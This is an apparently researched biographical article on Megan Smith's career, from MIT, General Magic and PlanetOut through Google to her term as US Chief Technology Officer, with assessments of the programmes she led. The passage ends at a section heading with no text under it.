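# Megan Smith: from MIT and Google to US Chief Technology Officer

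## Engineer and chief executive: MIT, General Magic and PlanetOut

Megan Smith is an American mechanical engineer and technology executive who served as the third US Chief Technology Officer, a White House adviser on technology, data and innovation, from September 2014 to January 2017. She earned two degrees at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in 1986 and 1988, then worked for Apple in Tokyo and for General Magic, a Silicon Valley start-up that tried to build something like a smartphone in the early 1990s. In 1996 she joined PlanetOut, an online community for gay and lesbian people, and about two years later became its chief executive. She moved to Google in 2003 and stayed eleven years. After the White House she founded shift7, a company that finds existing solutions to social, environmental and economic problems and helps them spread. She did nearly all of this in teams,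 and more than once took over work that somebody else had begun, so identifying which results were hers takes some care.

### MIT and the solar car

Both of Smith's degrees are in mechanical engineering, but she did her master's research at the Media Lab, MIT's lab for experimental work with computers and media. In *MIT students interview Megan Smith, U.S. CTO and 2015 Commencement speaker* (MIT News, 2015), she recalled that Media Lab students in the 1980s already organized their days by email, while the mechanical engineers hardly used it and kept more to their own labs.

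Her thesis, *Tactile interface for three-dimensional computer-simulated environments* (1988), was about letting people feel a simulated object as well as see it. Its subtitle is "experimentation and the design of a brake-motor device". A brake can only resist the hand, which can convincingly simulate a wall, while a motor can push back as a spring or a moving object would. She continued to work on hardware at General Magic.

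Smith has named two advisers. Woodie Flowers, a professor of mechanical engineering, appears beside her in MIT's record of the thesis. The other was Alan Kay, a computer scientist who had been at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and who in the 1970s had drawn children sitting under a tree with what were, in effect, tablet computers. The advice she remembered from Kay was to know what he was bad at, not to worry about it, and to find teammates who loved doing it. (She kept up her ties with MIT and later sat on its governing board.)

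She was also on the MIT student team that built a solar-powered car and took it to Australia in November 1987 for the first World Solar Challenge, a 3,005-kilometre race from Darwin to Adelaide. *Sunraycer Odyssey*, by MacCready, an engineer whose company helped design the winning car, lists 24 starters and 13 finishers. General Motors won in 44.9 hours of running time, using spacecraft-quality solar cells and help from its subsidiary Hughes Aircraft. Ford of Australia came second, 23 hours later. The sixth-placed team took more than 98 hours, according to Aurora's *World Solar Challenge 1987*. MIT is not among the first six teams there, so it came seventh at best.

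### General Magic

After MIT, Smith went to Tokyo to work for Apple Japan. Years later, she told the MIT students about flying to San Diego while in that job to meet two Media Lab friends. As she got off the plane, she realised that they had planned the whole trip by email, without speaking on the telephone. She thought that the whole future would be like that.

General Magic was founded on much the same idea. Marc Porat, Bill Atkinson and Andy Hertzfeld spun it out of Apple in 1989 or 1990 (accounts differ) to make what The Kamla Show's *MEGAN SMITH ON GENERAL MAGIC* calls a "pocket crystal", a personal communicator for the time after the desktop computer. According to the makers of the documentary General Magic, which premiered at the Tribeca festival in 2018, General Magic had AT&T, Sony and Motorola as partners, took in $200 million and listed its shares on the Nasdaq, but still collapsed.

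Sony put the first device, the Magic Link, on sale in 1994. Its touchscreen showed a drawing of a desk. The user tapped the telephone to make a call, the datebook to see appointments or a postcard to write a message, and went through a door into a hallway to reach other functions. A built-in modem sent messages over a telephone line to a dedicated network run by AT&T. General Magic had also written a programming language that let a message carry instructions for the network to follow, so a user could in principle send out a small program to find a flight, then wait for the answer.

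Very few people bought one. The Computer History Museum, announcing a screening of the film with Smith on the panel, attributed this to timing, saying that few people had mobile phones, there were no fast mobile networks, and the world of 1995 "was not ready". There is a good deal of truth in this, though it is the kindest explanation available and comes from an event with the company's founders on stage. A device for communicating anywhere was not much use if it had to sit next to a telephone socket. The timing was also bad because the World Wide Web was opening to the public just as AT&T launched a closed network that did less.

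Sources differ on how senior Smith was at General Magic. MIT MechE's *Alumni Spotlight*, a profile by her old department, calls her a product designer. Salon's *We're here, we're queer, we're media moguls* (2000), written when she was running PlanetOut, says she led product development. The Kamla Show interviewed her about the hardware problems the team faced, which fits either description. Neither profile identifies a component or feature as hers, and "product designer" is the safer description.

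General Magic is famous now mostly for what its staff did next. Tony Fadell worked on the iPod and iPhone, Andy Rubin built Android, Pierre Omidyar founded eBay and Kevin Lynch led work on the Apple Watch. The film's makers put Smith's White House post in the same list and credit the whole modern mobile industry to people who learned their craft at the company. That claim is arguable for the alumni as a group, but it doesn't hold for Smith. She spent a few years at General Magic working on a device that failed, and she had left hardware for online media years before the iPod, the iPhone, Android or the Apple Watch existed.

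### PlanetOut's business

Tom Rielly, not Smith, founded PlanetOut in 1995 as a forum on Microsoft's online service. In April 1996, with Rielly as president and Jon Huggett as chief executive, the company raised $3 million from America Online (AOL) and the venture capital firm Sequoia. When it opened on the web that September, it had a staff of 25 and another 150 people working remotely in ten countries, according to a press release issued with Yahoo.

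Smith joined PlanetOut as chief operating officer in 1996, and the company nearly collapsed while she held the post. Rielly lost the presidency late that year. In January 1997 Sequoia pulled out, Huggett left and Rielly returned as interim chief executive. AOL and most of the other investors stayed. When Smith took over about 1998, the company had a known name and a powerful partner but had recently been in trouble.

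When Salon interviewed Smith in April 2000, PlanetOut had 485,000 registered members and 200 advertisers, and AOL held 12 percent of the company. Smith described the business as "a version of AOL that's vertical", offering news, chat rooms, discussion boards and an internet radio show to one section of the public. It had several sources of revenue.

- Advertisers and sponsors paid to reach the members. Smith's pitch was that gay and lesbian Americans had $450 billion to spend and were hard to find by other means.
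- AOL, Yahoo, Netscape and Lycos had PlanetOut run the gay and lesbian sections of their own sites, which brought in licensing and syndication income.
- Members could take a PlanetOut Visa card, or join a benefits scheme modelled on that of AARP, the American association for older people. The scheme included car insurance for unmarried couples, which gay couples found hard to buy.

The list does not include subscriptions. PlanetOut had launched personal ads in 1997, while Smith was chief operating officer, but did not charge for them.

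Some of the growth clearly happened while she was in charge. The E-Commerce Times reported the Lycos agreement in the week of PlanetOut's fourth anniversary, in 1999, and quoted her as chief executive. She oversaw a redesign of the site and an advertising campaign in ten national magazines and more than a hundred gay and lesbian publications and websites, as described in InternetNews' *PlanetOut Launches New Site, Multi-Million Dollar Campaign*. She also helped to start Communities Inc., a group of companies, including NetNoir and Latino Link, that served particular communities through AOL. Their managers held a weekly call to discuss what was working.

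Smith told Salon that PlanetOut was the first company focused on gay people to win venture backing. If so, the credit belongs to Rielly and Huggett, who were running the company when it raised that round in April 1996. Under Smith, PlanetOut raised $16.4 million in the year to the middle of 2000, according to West Side Spirit's *Building the Gay Web* (2000). The same article's figures show PlanetOut growing more slowly than its rival Gay.com. PlanetOut had 550,000 members by then and was adding about 10,000 a week. Gay.com, which had raised $23 million and had started registering members only in February, was adding 100,000 a month.

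### Members who could lose their jobs

As an online gay community, PlanetOut held information that could ruin its members if disclosed. Smith told Salon that employers in 39 states could fire someone for being gay. AOL had already disclosed a gay member's identity to the US military. Smith said that PlanetOut broke that story, even though AOL was its partner.

PlanetOut responded by posting its privacy policy prominently and making personal details optional. About 30 percent of users agreed to let the company pass their names and contact details to advertisers and to non-profit groups, such as the family organisation PFLAG. If that share held across the registered membership, it would be roughly 145,000 people. Because the policy relied on consent, a closeted member could disclose almost nothing. It also conflicted somewhat with the business, since advertisers would pay for the same facts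 that could get a member fired. Smith did not say in the interview what PlanetOut would do if the authorities asked for a member's name, the situation in which AOL had failed.

### The merger that failed and the merger that went through

In March 2000 PlanetOut signed a letter of intent to merge with Liberation Publications, the publisher of The Advocate, the best-known American gay news magazine. Liberation was then buying Out, a lifestyle monthly. Writers Write's *PlanetOut and Liberation Publications to Merge* (2000) gives The Advocate's circulation as 88,000 and Out's as 115,000. Smith estimated that the two made up 87 percent of the national distribution of gay magazines. She compared the plan to the merger of AOL and Time Warner, announced that January. Advertisers would buy print and web space together, and PlanetOut would have much more to publish.

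PlanetOut and Liberation had only a letter of intent, and the timing was bad because technology shares had peaked two weeks earlier. Writers Write's *PlanetOut Acquires Gay and Lesbian Travel Publication, Out & About* (2000) reports a smaller deal that did go through that spring, the purchase of a travel newsletter. The Liberation merger went on hold, and the two companies called it off on 8 March 2001. A PlanetOut spokesman told Wockner, in *PLANETOUT AND ADVOCATE WILL NOT MERGE*, that "the terms of the letter of intent reflected another time."

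By then PlanetOut had found another partner in Online Partners, the owner of Gay.com. Later accounts disagree about when the two combined. The Los Angeles Business Journal puts it in late 2000, while GLBT History Month's *Lowell Selvin*, a profile of the man who ran the merged company, has 2001. Documents from the time mostly clear this up:

- Lambda's *News from the International LGBT Community* (2000), in an issue dated 1 November 2000, reported that the companies "are merging".
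- The new parent company, later PlanetOut Inc., dates from December 2000, according to the prospectus figures in Star Observer's *Gay.com on the block for US$55 million*. A letter in the files of the SEC, the US stock-market regulator, also gives 2000 as the year of incorporation.
- On 9 March 2001 the deal was still open. In Writers Write's *Liberation and PlanetOut Cancel Merger Plans* (2001), Liberation's president looked ahead to the day when PlanetOut and Online Partners would "complete their merger transaction", and Smith called a successful merger her current priority.

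So the companies agreed to merge in 2000 and completed the merger in 2001, after 9 March. The late-2000 date is when the holding company was formed.

On 1 March 2001 PlanetOut and Gay.com laid off 29 of their 126 employees. The spokesman told Wockner that investors were demanding a profit by the end of the year, but the merged company lost $16.5 million in 2001.

### How long she was chief executive

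Smith was probably chief executive of PlanetOut for about three years. She held the post in 1999 and still held it on 9 March 2001. In the spring of 2003, Lowell Selvin announced the merged company's first profitable quarter as its president and chief executive. According to the GLBT History Month profile, he also led the merger, so he seems likely to have taken charge when the companies combined. According to the MIT department's profile, Smith spent two years as chief operating officer and "an additional five" as chief executive, which would run from 1998 to 2003, but reporting from the time does not support this. The seven years better match her whole time at PlanetOut, from 1996 until she left for Google.

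Smith probably shares the credit for the merger, since she was running one of the two companies when they agreed to it. It is harder to credit her with the recovery. The Advocate reported that the profitable quarter, which ended on 31 March 2003, was the eighth in a row of rising revenue, and that run began in the spring of 2001, around the time of the merger. The money came largely from subscriptions, which PlanetOut had not sold in 2000. Gay.com's owner was already selling a premium service at $9.95 a month, according to Adweek's *IQ News*. PlanetOut's *Proxy Statement/Prospectus* (2009) recounts that the merged company began charging for premium membership on both sites in 2001. By the first half of 2004, subscriptions brought in 68 percent of revenue, against 24 percent from advertising. Smith's PlanetOut did contribute a brand, several hundred thousand members and the free personal ads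 on which its own paid version was built.

Under Selvin, PlanetOut also went public, trading on the Nasdaq from October 2004 under the ticker symbol LGBT. It was the first gay-focused business on a major exchange, according to The Advocate's *PlanetOut first gay-focused company to go public* (2004). The shares opened at $9.26, well below the $12 to $14 the company had hoped for, and closed the day at $10.40. A year later, still under Selvin, PlanetOut bought The Advocate's publisher after all, for $31.1 million (The Advocate, 2005). Smith had by then been at Google for about two years.

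## Google: acquisitions, philanthropy and Google[x], 2003 to 2014

Smith joined Google in 2003 and became its vice president of new business development. Her team dealt with the outside companies whose technology, content or cooperation Google's products needed. According to *Megan Smith*, her official Obama White House biography, she managed early-stage partnerships, pilot projects and technology licences across all of Google's engineering and product teams, and led purchases of other companies. She spent nine years in business development and then, from 2012, two years at Google[x], the company's laboratory for long-range projects, which is why her biographies give both nine and eleven years at Google.

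Smith co-led the early work with publishers for Google Book Search, according to LittleSis' *Megan Smith*. Mangalindan (2014) wrote in *How Google X's Megan Smith is helping women in tech* that Smith and her team made the first Android deals with handset makers and mobile carriers. These deals mattered because Google relied on other companies to build and sell the phones. Through them, Smith contributed to the modern smartphone on the commercial side after her time at General Magic.

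Smith told Mangalindan that she liked to work at the beginning of projects and handed them off once they were stable. This makes her contribution hard to trace, since other people did most of the work the public saw.

### Picasa, Where2 and Keyhole

The three purchases named in her official biography all date from 2004, her first full year at Google. Google bought Picasa first, in July. *Google Grabs 3-D Mapping Startup* (Hicks, 2004) described Picasa as a digital photo company in Pasadena, California. Its program organised the pictures on a user's computer. Google gave the program away, added online albums, and retired it in 2016 in favour of Google Photos.

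Where2 Technologies was four programmers working in the spare bedroom of a Sydney flat. Two of them, Lars Rasmussen and Noel Gordon, tell the story in Atlassian's *Finding the Way to Google Maps*. Online maps were slow because the server drew each one when a user asked for it. Where2 drew everything in advance, cut it into tiles and sent only the tiles visible on the user's screen. The company was nearly broke by the time Yahoo launched a mapping service and a venture capital firm backed out. Ram Shriram, an early Google investor, suggested that competition from Yahoo might make Google want to buy Where2. Where2 had written a separate program, but Google wanted a map that ran inside the web browser, so the four spent three weeks making a browser version and showed it to Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Google bought the company in October 2004 and launched Google Maps the following February.

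Keyhole, which Google bought the same month, was a much more established business. It had been selling its software for about three years and had over ten thousand customers, including the US government's mapping agency. The software streamed satellite and aerial images to a personal computer, so a user could type an address and zoom down to it from space. Google renamed the product Google Earth in 2005.

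Google also added Keyhole's images to Google Maps. According to Atlassian, this came from a lunchtime bet, for a dinner, that the Maps team could not do it in about four weeks, and the team did it in five days.

### What "led the acquisition" can mean

The Keyhole purchase is the best of the three for working out what Smith did, because several people involved have described it. Keyhole co-founder Chikai Ohazama told Duindam (2006), in *The Freedom to Express*, that Sergey Brin, Google's other co-founder, discovered the product, recognised its value and contacted the company. Brian McClendon, another Keyhole co-founder, recalled in an interview for TED (2025) that a big argument for the deal was Google's willingness to pay for as much satellite imagery as Keyhole could handle.

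Jonathan Rosenberg, Google's head of product management, spoke for the company when it announced its purchase of Keyhole, and he wrote the post about it on Google's blog (Rosenberg, 2004). Keyhole's chief executive, John Hanke, stayed on to run the group inside Google, according to InternetNews' *Google Unfolds 3D Mapping Acquisition*. Page and Brin continued to back the group, according to *You Are Here*, Truthdig's review of a memoir by Keyhole's Bill Kilday.

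Other people found Keyhole, built its product and ran it after the sale. "Led" here probably means that Smith led the work between Brin's first interest and the signed contract, as a head of business development normally would. That work includes agreeing a price, checking the company's finances and licences, and settling what happens to its staff, and deals often fail at that stage. It is hard to judge from outside how well she did it, partly because Google did not disclose the terms, as IQT's press release *Google Acquires Keyhole Corporation* (2004) makes clear.

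The claim has also grown a little over time. A biography that Unreasonable Group published soon after Smith moved to Google[x] says she "led many of the company's early acquisitions" and names Keyhole and Where2, with the later products in brackets. The White House biography says she led the acquisitions of "Google Earth, Google Maps, and Picasa". Google could not have bought Google Earth or Google Maps, because neither existed until Google's own staff and the newcomers made them. MIT MechE's wording, "the technology that became" those products, is more accurate.

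### Taking over Google.org

When Google went public in 2004, Page and Brin promised to put about 1 percent of its equity and profits, plus some employee time, into philanthropy. They set up Google.org inside the company so that it could invest in businesses and lobby as well as make grants. Its first director was Larry Brilliant, an epidemiologist who had helped lead the campaign against smallpox.

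Google.org's early years went badly, as Suzie Boss recounts in *Do No Evil* in Stanford Social Innovation Review. It did not settle on its five initiatives, including one for renewable energy cheaper than coal, until January 2008. Brilliant said the initiatives would guide its giving for five to ten years. By mid-2008 it had more than 40 staff. They worked in separate health, development and climate teams and had little to do with the rest of Google. Outside charities complained of slow answers and changing goals. A former staff member described "an inability to say yes, for fear of saying yes to the wrong thing".

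A strategic review in autumn 2008 dropped support for entrepreneurs in poor countries, one of the five initiatives, except for grants that Google had already promised. On 23 February 2009 Brilliant announced that he would become the company's "Chief Philanthropy Evangelist" and that Smith would take over daily management while keeping her business development job. His post, Google (2009), explained the change by saying that Google.org had achieved most when it used the company's strengths in technology and information. Google had therefore decided to move towards engineering before Smith took charge, and her role was to carry out that decision.

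Smith ran Google.org much like the rest of Google. She moved most of its staff into the company's ordinary departments, so that engineers reported to engineering managers and partnership staff to partnership managers. Anyone proposing a project had to answer detailed questions about the technology and staff it would need, and to justify it by its social benefit instead of its revenue. She paused new investments in for-profit social ventures. Most of Google.org's original leaders left during 2009. Smith argued against grants that made no use of the talents of Google's almost 10,000 engineers.

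### What Google.org built

Earth Engine was the first project to go through the new process. Rebecca Moore, an engineer on Google's mapping team, proposed it after working with forest scientists who needed a better way to measure rainforest destruction. She wanted to run large collections of existing satellite images through Google's computers. Smith liked the scale of the idea, and Moore got permission to build a prototype with a small team. She showed it at the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, and Google launched the full version a year later at the climate talks in Mexico.

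Google used the system to make the most detailed forest map of Mexico to date. In Google's *Tech for good* (2011), Smith said that the processing would have taken one computer two years and that Google did it in less than a day. Matching that speed would take over 700 such computers, which few forestry departments could have bought. The idea was Moore's, but Smith deserves some credit for a process that let an engineer from another department propose it. Under Brilliant, one Google engineer had complained that Google.org was not using tools like Google Earth.

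Crisis Response became well known after the earthquake in Haiti in January 2010. Within days, Google released Person Finder, a database where people could post or look up information about the missing, and the US State Department put it on its home page. Aid workers used Google Map Maker to get around Port-au-Prince. Google also gave more than $1 million.

Google for Nonprofits, which offers charities the company's products free or at a discount, was less of a departure, because Google was already giving them office software and free search advertising. Under Brilliant, Google.org had stayed separate from those programmes because it did not want its philanthropy to look like marketing.

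### Was it a cutback?

On a Fast Company blog, Anya Kamenetz wondered whether the change at Google.org was a "cutback in disguise", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Debating Google.org's Revamp*. She pointed out that Google had given Smith the job in addition to another one and would rely more on engineers' spare project time.

The figures in Boss's article only partly support her. Google.org's staff roughly doubled, from 40-odd in 2008 to 80 in 2010. Its budget for 2010 was $50 million, compared with an average of about $58 million a year under its first three-year budget. Charities that had hoped for money lost far more. The Google Foundation, the grant-making body within Google.org, awarded $1.3 million in 2009.

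Google answered with figures for the whole company. Jacquelline Fuller, Google.org's advocacy director, said that Google gave $170 million in 2009 and met the founders' promise. That total looks generous beside 1 percent of the company's profits, which would have been about $65 million, but it included donated advertising, and only a fraction of it went through Google.org. Google also said it had no totals for earlier years, so outsiders could not check whether its giving had declined. For 2010, Google reported giving more than $145 million in cash to charities and universities, or $184 million including advertising, other products and Google.org's technology projects.

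These totals do not address Boss's more basic objection. If Google.org looked for projects that only Google could do, it would overlook cheap, low-tech measures that might do as much good, and it had just lost most of the people who knew about development. HuffPost's *Can Google Change the World?* defended Smith's approach and argued that pairing engineers with outside experts was already producing useful tools, such as PowerMeter, which showed households how much electricity they were using.

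PowerMeter turned out to be a poor example, since Google closed it in 2011. Google ended the cheap renewable energy project the same year. Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from people's searches, had started before Smith took over. According to Communications of the ACM, she told a computing conference that it was 89 percent accurate on seasonal flu. It later badly overestimated a flu season, and Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015. Smith had said in 2011 that some pilots would fail and that a philanthropy with no failures was taking no risks. That position is reasonable, though it is easier for a company to hold than for a charity that needs a tool to still be available the next year.

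Earth Engine and Crisis Response lasted, and so did some of the thinking. Fuller, who later ran Google.org, still said in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Interview with Jacquelline Fuller* (2017) that it looked for places where Google brought "something unique to the table".

### Google[x] and Solve for X

Brin invited Smith to Google[x] in 2012. The laboratory was then working on self-driving cars, the Google Glass headset and Project Loon, a plan to provide internet access from balloons. Mangalindan wrote that Smith worked closely with its Rapid Evaluation Team, a small group that tested far-fetched ideas. Her biographies highlight two projects from these years, both programmes for people outside the lab.

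She created the first, Solve for X, with Astro Teller, the director of Google[x], and Eric Schmidt, Google's chairman. At this yearly meeting, inventors and scientists presented "moonshots", proposals that combined a huge problem, a radical solution and a breakthrough technology that might make it work. Google then put the talks online. TechCentral reported that proposals at the first meeting, in early 2012, included low-energy desalination and launch towers 20 kilometres high for spacecraft.

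Solve for X stayed small. *Solve for X* (Smith and Teller, 2013) reported 50 participants and 18 proposals at the second meeting, and *Solve for X 2014* (Smith and Teller, 2014) reported 60 participants and 18 proposals. These figures don't show whether the event helped any proposal advance, though Teller and Smith (2012) had promised only a forum and had ruled out using it to build an investment portfolio or a new line of business.

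### Women Techmakers

In 2012, Smith and several other Google employees founded Women Techmakers, which began as a yearly event for women at Google I/O, the company's conference for software developers. Speakers included Susan Wojcicki, the head of YouTube, and Diane Greene, a founder of the software company VMware. The event was meant to make women in technology more visible, part of a wider case for mixed technical teams that Smith continued to make at the White House. She complained to Mangalindan that a film about Steve Jobs had left out Susan Kare, who designed almost all the icons on the early Macintosh.

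The programme became much bigger than Solve for X, mostly under Natalie Villalobos, who led it from 2013 and added scholarships and a membership scheme. According to Women Techmakers, its events came to reach more than 100,000 women a year in 190 countries. In 2025 it had over 95,000 members and 2,600 volunteer "ambassadors" who organised local events, according to WiT Regatta's *Women Techmakers*.

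Google gave up the programme that October. Gold reported for CNN in *‘Their history is just erased’* that Google had handed it to Technovation, a non-profit that teaches technology to girls, and told members in a short email. Google also deleted years of their videos and posts, which some had been using as proof of their work. Google is paying Technovation to support the members, so the programme may well survive, but without the direct link to Google that many members valued.

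### The Malala Fund

Smith co-founded the Malala Fund in her first year at Google[x], though it was not a Google project. In October 2012, a Taliban gunman shot Malala Yousafzai, a Pakistani schoolgirl who had campaigned for girls' education. Smith introduced the fund in an article the next month. The fund aims for girls to complete 12 years of safe, good schooling, according to Introductions Necessary's *Megan Smith*. Smith was an adviser to the fund, and another co-founder, Shiza Shahid, was its first chief executive.

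## The post of US Chief Technology Officer and what Smith did in it

The US Chief Technology Officer (US CTO) works in the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House's science office. The US CTO has a small staff and little money, unlike a company's chief technology officer, who usually directs engineers and controls a budget. The Center for Presidential Transition's *Chief Technology Officer*, a job description from about the end of Smith's term, lists four deputies and 20 to 25 full-time employees. In an interview with MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (*U.S. CTO Smith to be 2015 speaker*), Smith called herself a "technology renovation officer", though she did not directly oversee most federal technology work.

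Smith held the rank of assistant to the president, which gave her access. Aneesh Chopra, the first US CTO, said the same rank made him one of 25 advisers who met every morning in the West Wing.

### A job without a description

Barack Obama promised to create the post in November 2007, while running for president. His campaign described something like a head of computing for the whole government, responsible for secure networks, open records and a shared wireless network for emergency crews. When he appointed Chopra, Virginia's secretary of technology, in April 2009, he described a broader and vaguer job of promoting innovation to create jobs, cut health costs and keep the country secure. A year later, the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Chief Technology Officer in the Obama Administration* (2010) found that the post still had no formal description. It warned that a CTO without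 legal powers or a dedicated budget might struggle to change anything in the agencies, and would depend on their own persuasiveness and the president's backing.

The new post also overlapped with that of the federal Chief Information Officer (CIO), who works in the White House budget office. According to FedScoop's *What, exactly, is a U.S. CTO?* (2020), Chopra's solution was for the CIO to lead on technology inside government and the CTO on technology outside it. In 2009, for example, the CIO created data.gov, a public site for federal data, and Chopra's office then looked after the companies and groups that used it. Tony Scott was CIO for most of Smith's term. Donovan and Cobert (2015) introduced him as the person who would get value from federal computing budgets, deliver digital services and protect government systems.

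The US Digital Service, a team of engineers and designers who build and repair government websites, was also separate from Smith's office, but the two worked together on policy and recruitment. ITPro's *VMware CIO quits firm to join White House* credits Scott's two predecessors as CIO with helping to set up the Digital Service.

Todd Park, the second US CTO, served from March 2012 to August 2014. He spent much of that time rescuing HealthCare.gov, the health insurance site that failed at its launch in 2013. He was also a key figure in starting the Presidential Innovation Fellows, which brings developers, designers and entrepreneurs into government temporarily. Smith inherited the fellowship, expanded it and prepared it to become permanent.

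### The appointment and her staff

Obama named Smith on 4 September 2014. His science adviser, John Holdren, wrote that she would guide the administration's information-technology policy and continue her predecessors' work (quoted in TechZone360's *Two Big Tech Names Are Headed to the White House*, 2014). Primack's *Obama makes it official* (2014) noted that the news surprised few people in the industry because Fortune had already reported the White House's interest in her. The Washington Post's *White House names Google’s Megan Smith the next Chief Technology Officer* (2014) called Smith and her new deputy "widely-respected technology world figures". She was the first woman in the post and, according to Sunlight Foundation's *Congress makes the role of U.S. chief technology officer permanent* (2017), the first holder with a technical background.

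Her second period on the MIT Corporation, the university's governing board, ended the same year. She had first served from 1988 to 1993 and returned in 2006. MIT News quotes her recalling the board's discussions about edX, which offers university courses online.

Obama named Alexander Macgillivray, a lawyer who had worked at Google and later been Twitter's general counsel, as Smith's deputy when he appointed her. Macgillivray succeeded Nicole Wong and covered big data, privacy, intellectual property and internet policy, according to Reuters' *Obama names former Google, Twitter officials to White House tech jobs* (2014). In May 2015 Macgillivray and Smith (2015) announced a second deputy, Ed Felten, a computer scientist who had published widely on technology law and worked with the Justice Department's antitrust division. In 2008, before the post existed, Felten had argued that a CTO could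 advise the president on every area of technology. He later worked on the White House's 2016 reports on artificial intelligence.

DJ Patil became chief data scientist, a position that OSTP created during Smith's term. Smith told FedScoop that "we added a lot of data science", one of the clearer changes she made to the office. She also wanted technologists in policy meetings from the start, alongside economists and lawyers. The White House's *Office of the Chief Technology Officer* page called this adding "TQ", for "tech quotient".

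### TechHire

Obama launched TechHire in 2015 to train adults for technical jobs, often through short courses. By January 2016 it had spread to 35 cities, states and rural areas. The main federal money came that June, when the Department of Labor awarded $150 million to 39 projects in 25 states. Each project had to be a partnership that included public employment agencies, training providers and non-profit groups linked to business. Smith helped launch and promote TechHire, but the Labor Department chose the projects and managed the grants.

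The department also paid for an unusually good test of the results. Vermette, Schaberg and Gasper (2024), in *Three-Year Impacts of the TechHire and Strengthening Working Families Initiative Grant Programs*, reported on 952 people who applied between April 2018 and January 2020 to five of the 53 projects funded by TechHire or a smaller sister scheme. The evaluators chose at random which applicants could use the services, then compared the two groups.

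After three years the services had made no difference to employment or earnings. About 76 percent of the people offered them worked at some point in the third year, compared with 80 percent of the control group, and both groups earned around $22,000 on average.

The simple before-and-after figures look much better. Gasper, Baier and Appel-Newby (2024) followed 13,029 participants in *Employment and Earnings Outcomes of TechHire and Strengthening Working Families Initiative* and found that 59 percent earned more in the second year after joining than in the year before. But people often sign up for training when they are out of work or badly paid, and many would have recovered anyway, as the trial's control group shows.

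Five projects may not represent all 53, and the trial covered only the federal grants, not every local TechHire effort. Still, the trial is the best evidence available, and its results are disappointing. In an earlier report, after two years, the Department of Labor's evaluators suggested two likely reasons. The projects had only modestly raised the share of people who completed training, and they had found it hard to involve employers.

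### Computer Science for All

On 30 January 2016 Obama announced Computer Science for All, a plan to teach the subject to every American pupil from kindergarten through high school. He asked Congress for $4 billion for the states over three years, and another $100 million for school districts. According to the Computing Research Association's *President Announces Huge New “Computer Science for All” Initiative!* (2016), the money would train teachers, provide teaching materials and build regional partnerships.

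Congress did not provide the $4 billion. The administration had requested it as mandatory spending, which would have required new revenue or cuts elsewhere to offset it, and NSTA, the science teachers' association, noted that House Republicans disliked the approach. By December Congress had not passed a budget for the year. Hadi Partovi, who ran the computer science charity Code.org, told supporters to assume that the next administration would not pay for the plan either, according to Slashdot's *White House Silence Seems To Confirm $4 Billion 'Computer Science For All'* (2016).

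The programme relied instead on money that agencies already controlled. The Verge Today's *Obama computer science for all funding* (2016) reported that the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency for basic research, planned to spend $120 million over five years. The NSF awarded $25 million in 2016 and planned another $20 million for 2017. Together these sums come to about 1 percent of what Obama had asked Congress for. They also had a narrower purpose, mainly research on how to prepare and support teachers.

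The White House's *A Year of Action Supporting Computer Science for All* (2016) listed other results that December. Fourteen more states had expanded computer science teaching, more than 500 organisations had made commitments, and over 2,000 classrooms were offering a new advanced course. Most of the commitments were for future work, and nobody had yet measured what pupils learned.

The reported rise in the share of schools teaching computer science probably comes from a looser definition. In January the White House's *Computer Science For All* (2016) page estimated the share at a quarter, counting only "high-quality" teaching that included programming. The December document put it at 40 percent, counting any school that reported at least one course.

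Much of this work had started without Smith. In December 2013, nine months before she arrived, Obama had appealed for more computer science teaching, according to the White House's *New Commitments to Support Computer Science Education* (2014). The NSF had already funded the new advanced course, and New York City, Arkansas and Washington State had plans of their own. Smith, the president, the NSF and Code.org share the credit for turning these efforts into a national campaign.

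### Image of STEM

Image of STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) was a smaller project and closer to Smith's own interests. It aimed to change how films and television portray technical people, especially in children's programmes. In her *Commencement Address 2016* at Smith College, a women's college in Massachusetts, she said that children's and family television showed 15 male programmers for every female one (Smith, 2016).

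The project had to rely on persuasion because the White House does not control whom studios cast. Smith told the graduates that she had just visited the set of *Hidden Figures*, a film about three black women who were NASA mathematicians. She had also begun a search with the national archivist for the lost original of the Declaration of Sentiments, the 1848 women's rights manifesto. She gave no later figure to compare with the 15 to 1, so it is impossible to say whether the campaign changed what children saw.

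### Open data and criminal justice

Chopra and Park had both made releasing government data a priority. Smith continued this work and added projects that used the data for specific purposes. In 2016 her office helped start the Opportunity Project, which invited companies, charities and universities to build tools from federal data and was still running in 2020.

Her office applied the same approach to policing and the courts. Under the Police Data Initiative, police departments published records of their work, such as the use of force, so residents could examine them. By January 2016, New Orleans and 25 other cities were working on it. At one event in New Orleans, a high school student named Grace Clark taught the police chief to write his first line of code. The Data-Driven Justice Initiative helped local governments use data to keep people with mental illness and minor charges out of jail.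 Cities and counties held the data and had to do most of the work, so they would be largely responsible for any change in policing or jail numbers.

### Her argument for inclusion

Smith defended all of these programmes on grounds of practicality as well as fairness. According to MIT MechE, she wrote after her keynote at the 2013 Grace Hopper Celebration, a conference for women in computing, that "diverse teams simply create better products and companies" and that the data on this was clear. She added that mixed teams can be less comfortable because things are less familiar. MIT News reported that she also promised "better bottom lines" at MIT's graduation in 2015.

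Her argument at Smith College was different and mainly about wasted talent. She said that bias wears down people's confidence and keeps them from using their abilities. Her evidence was largely historical. Katherine Johnson, one of the women in *Hidden Figures*, had calculated flight paths for the first Americans in space. At Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, two-thirds of the 10,000 staff were women. Smith also said that companies led by women currently received only 3 percent of venture funding.

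The history supports the argument about talent well. Women did difficult technical work whenever someone let them, and later accounts often left them out. The history is much weaker evidence that mixed teams make better products. Testing that would require comparing mixed teams with similar unmixed teams, and Bletchley offers no such comparison. Smith's favourite story from there, about an elite mathematical team whose neighbours called them "the girls", is good evidence of women's ability but little evidence of the benefits of mixing. Company profits would not settle the matter either, because a successful company can afford to recruit more widely.

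In the TechHire trial, opening up training did not lead to more work or higher pay. This complicates the practical side of Smith's case, because if bias and lack of access keep talented people out, opening up training should bring more of them in. Among participants as a whole, earnings rose more for men, white people and those who had already been to college. The studies suggest that training alone won't remove the barriers she described. They did not test her claim about products, because they did not examine the quality of anyone's technology.

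### The limits of advice, and the Google connection

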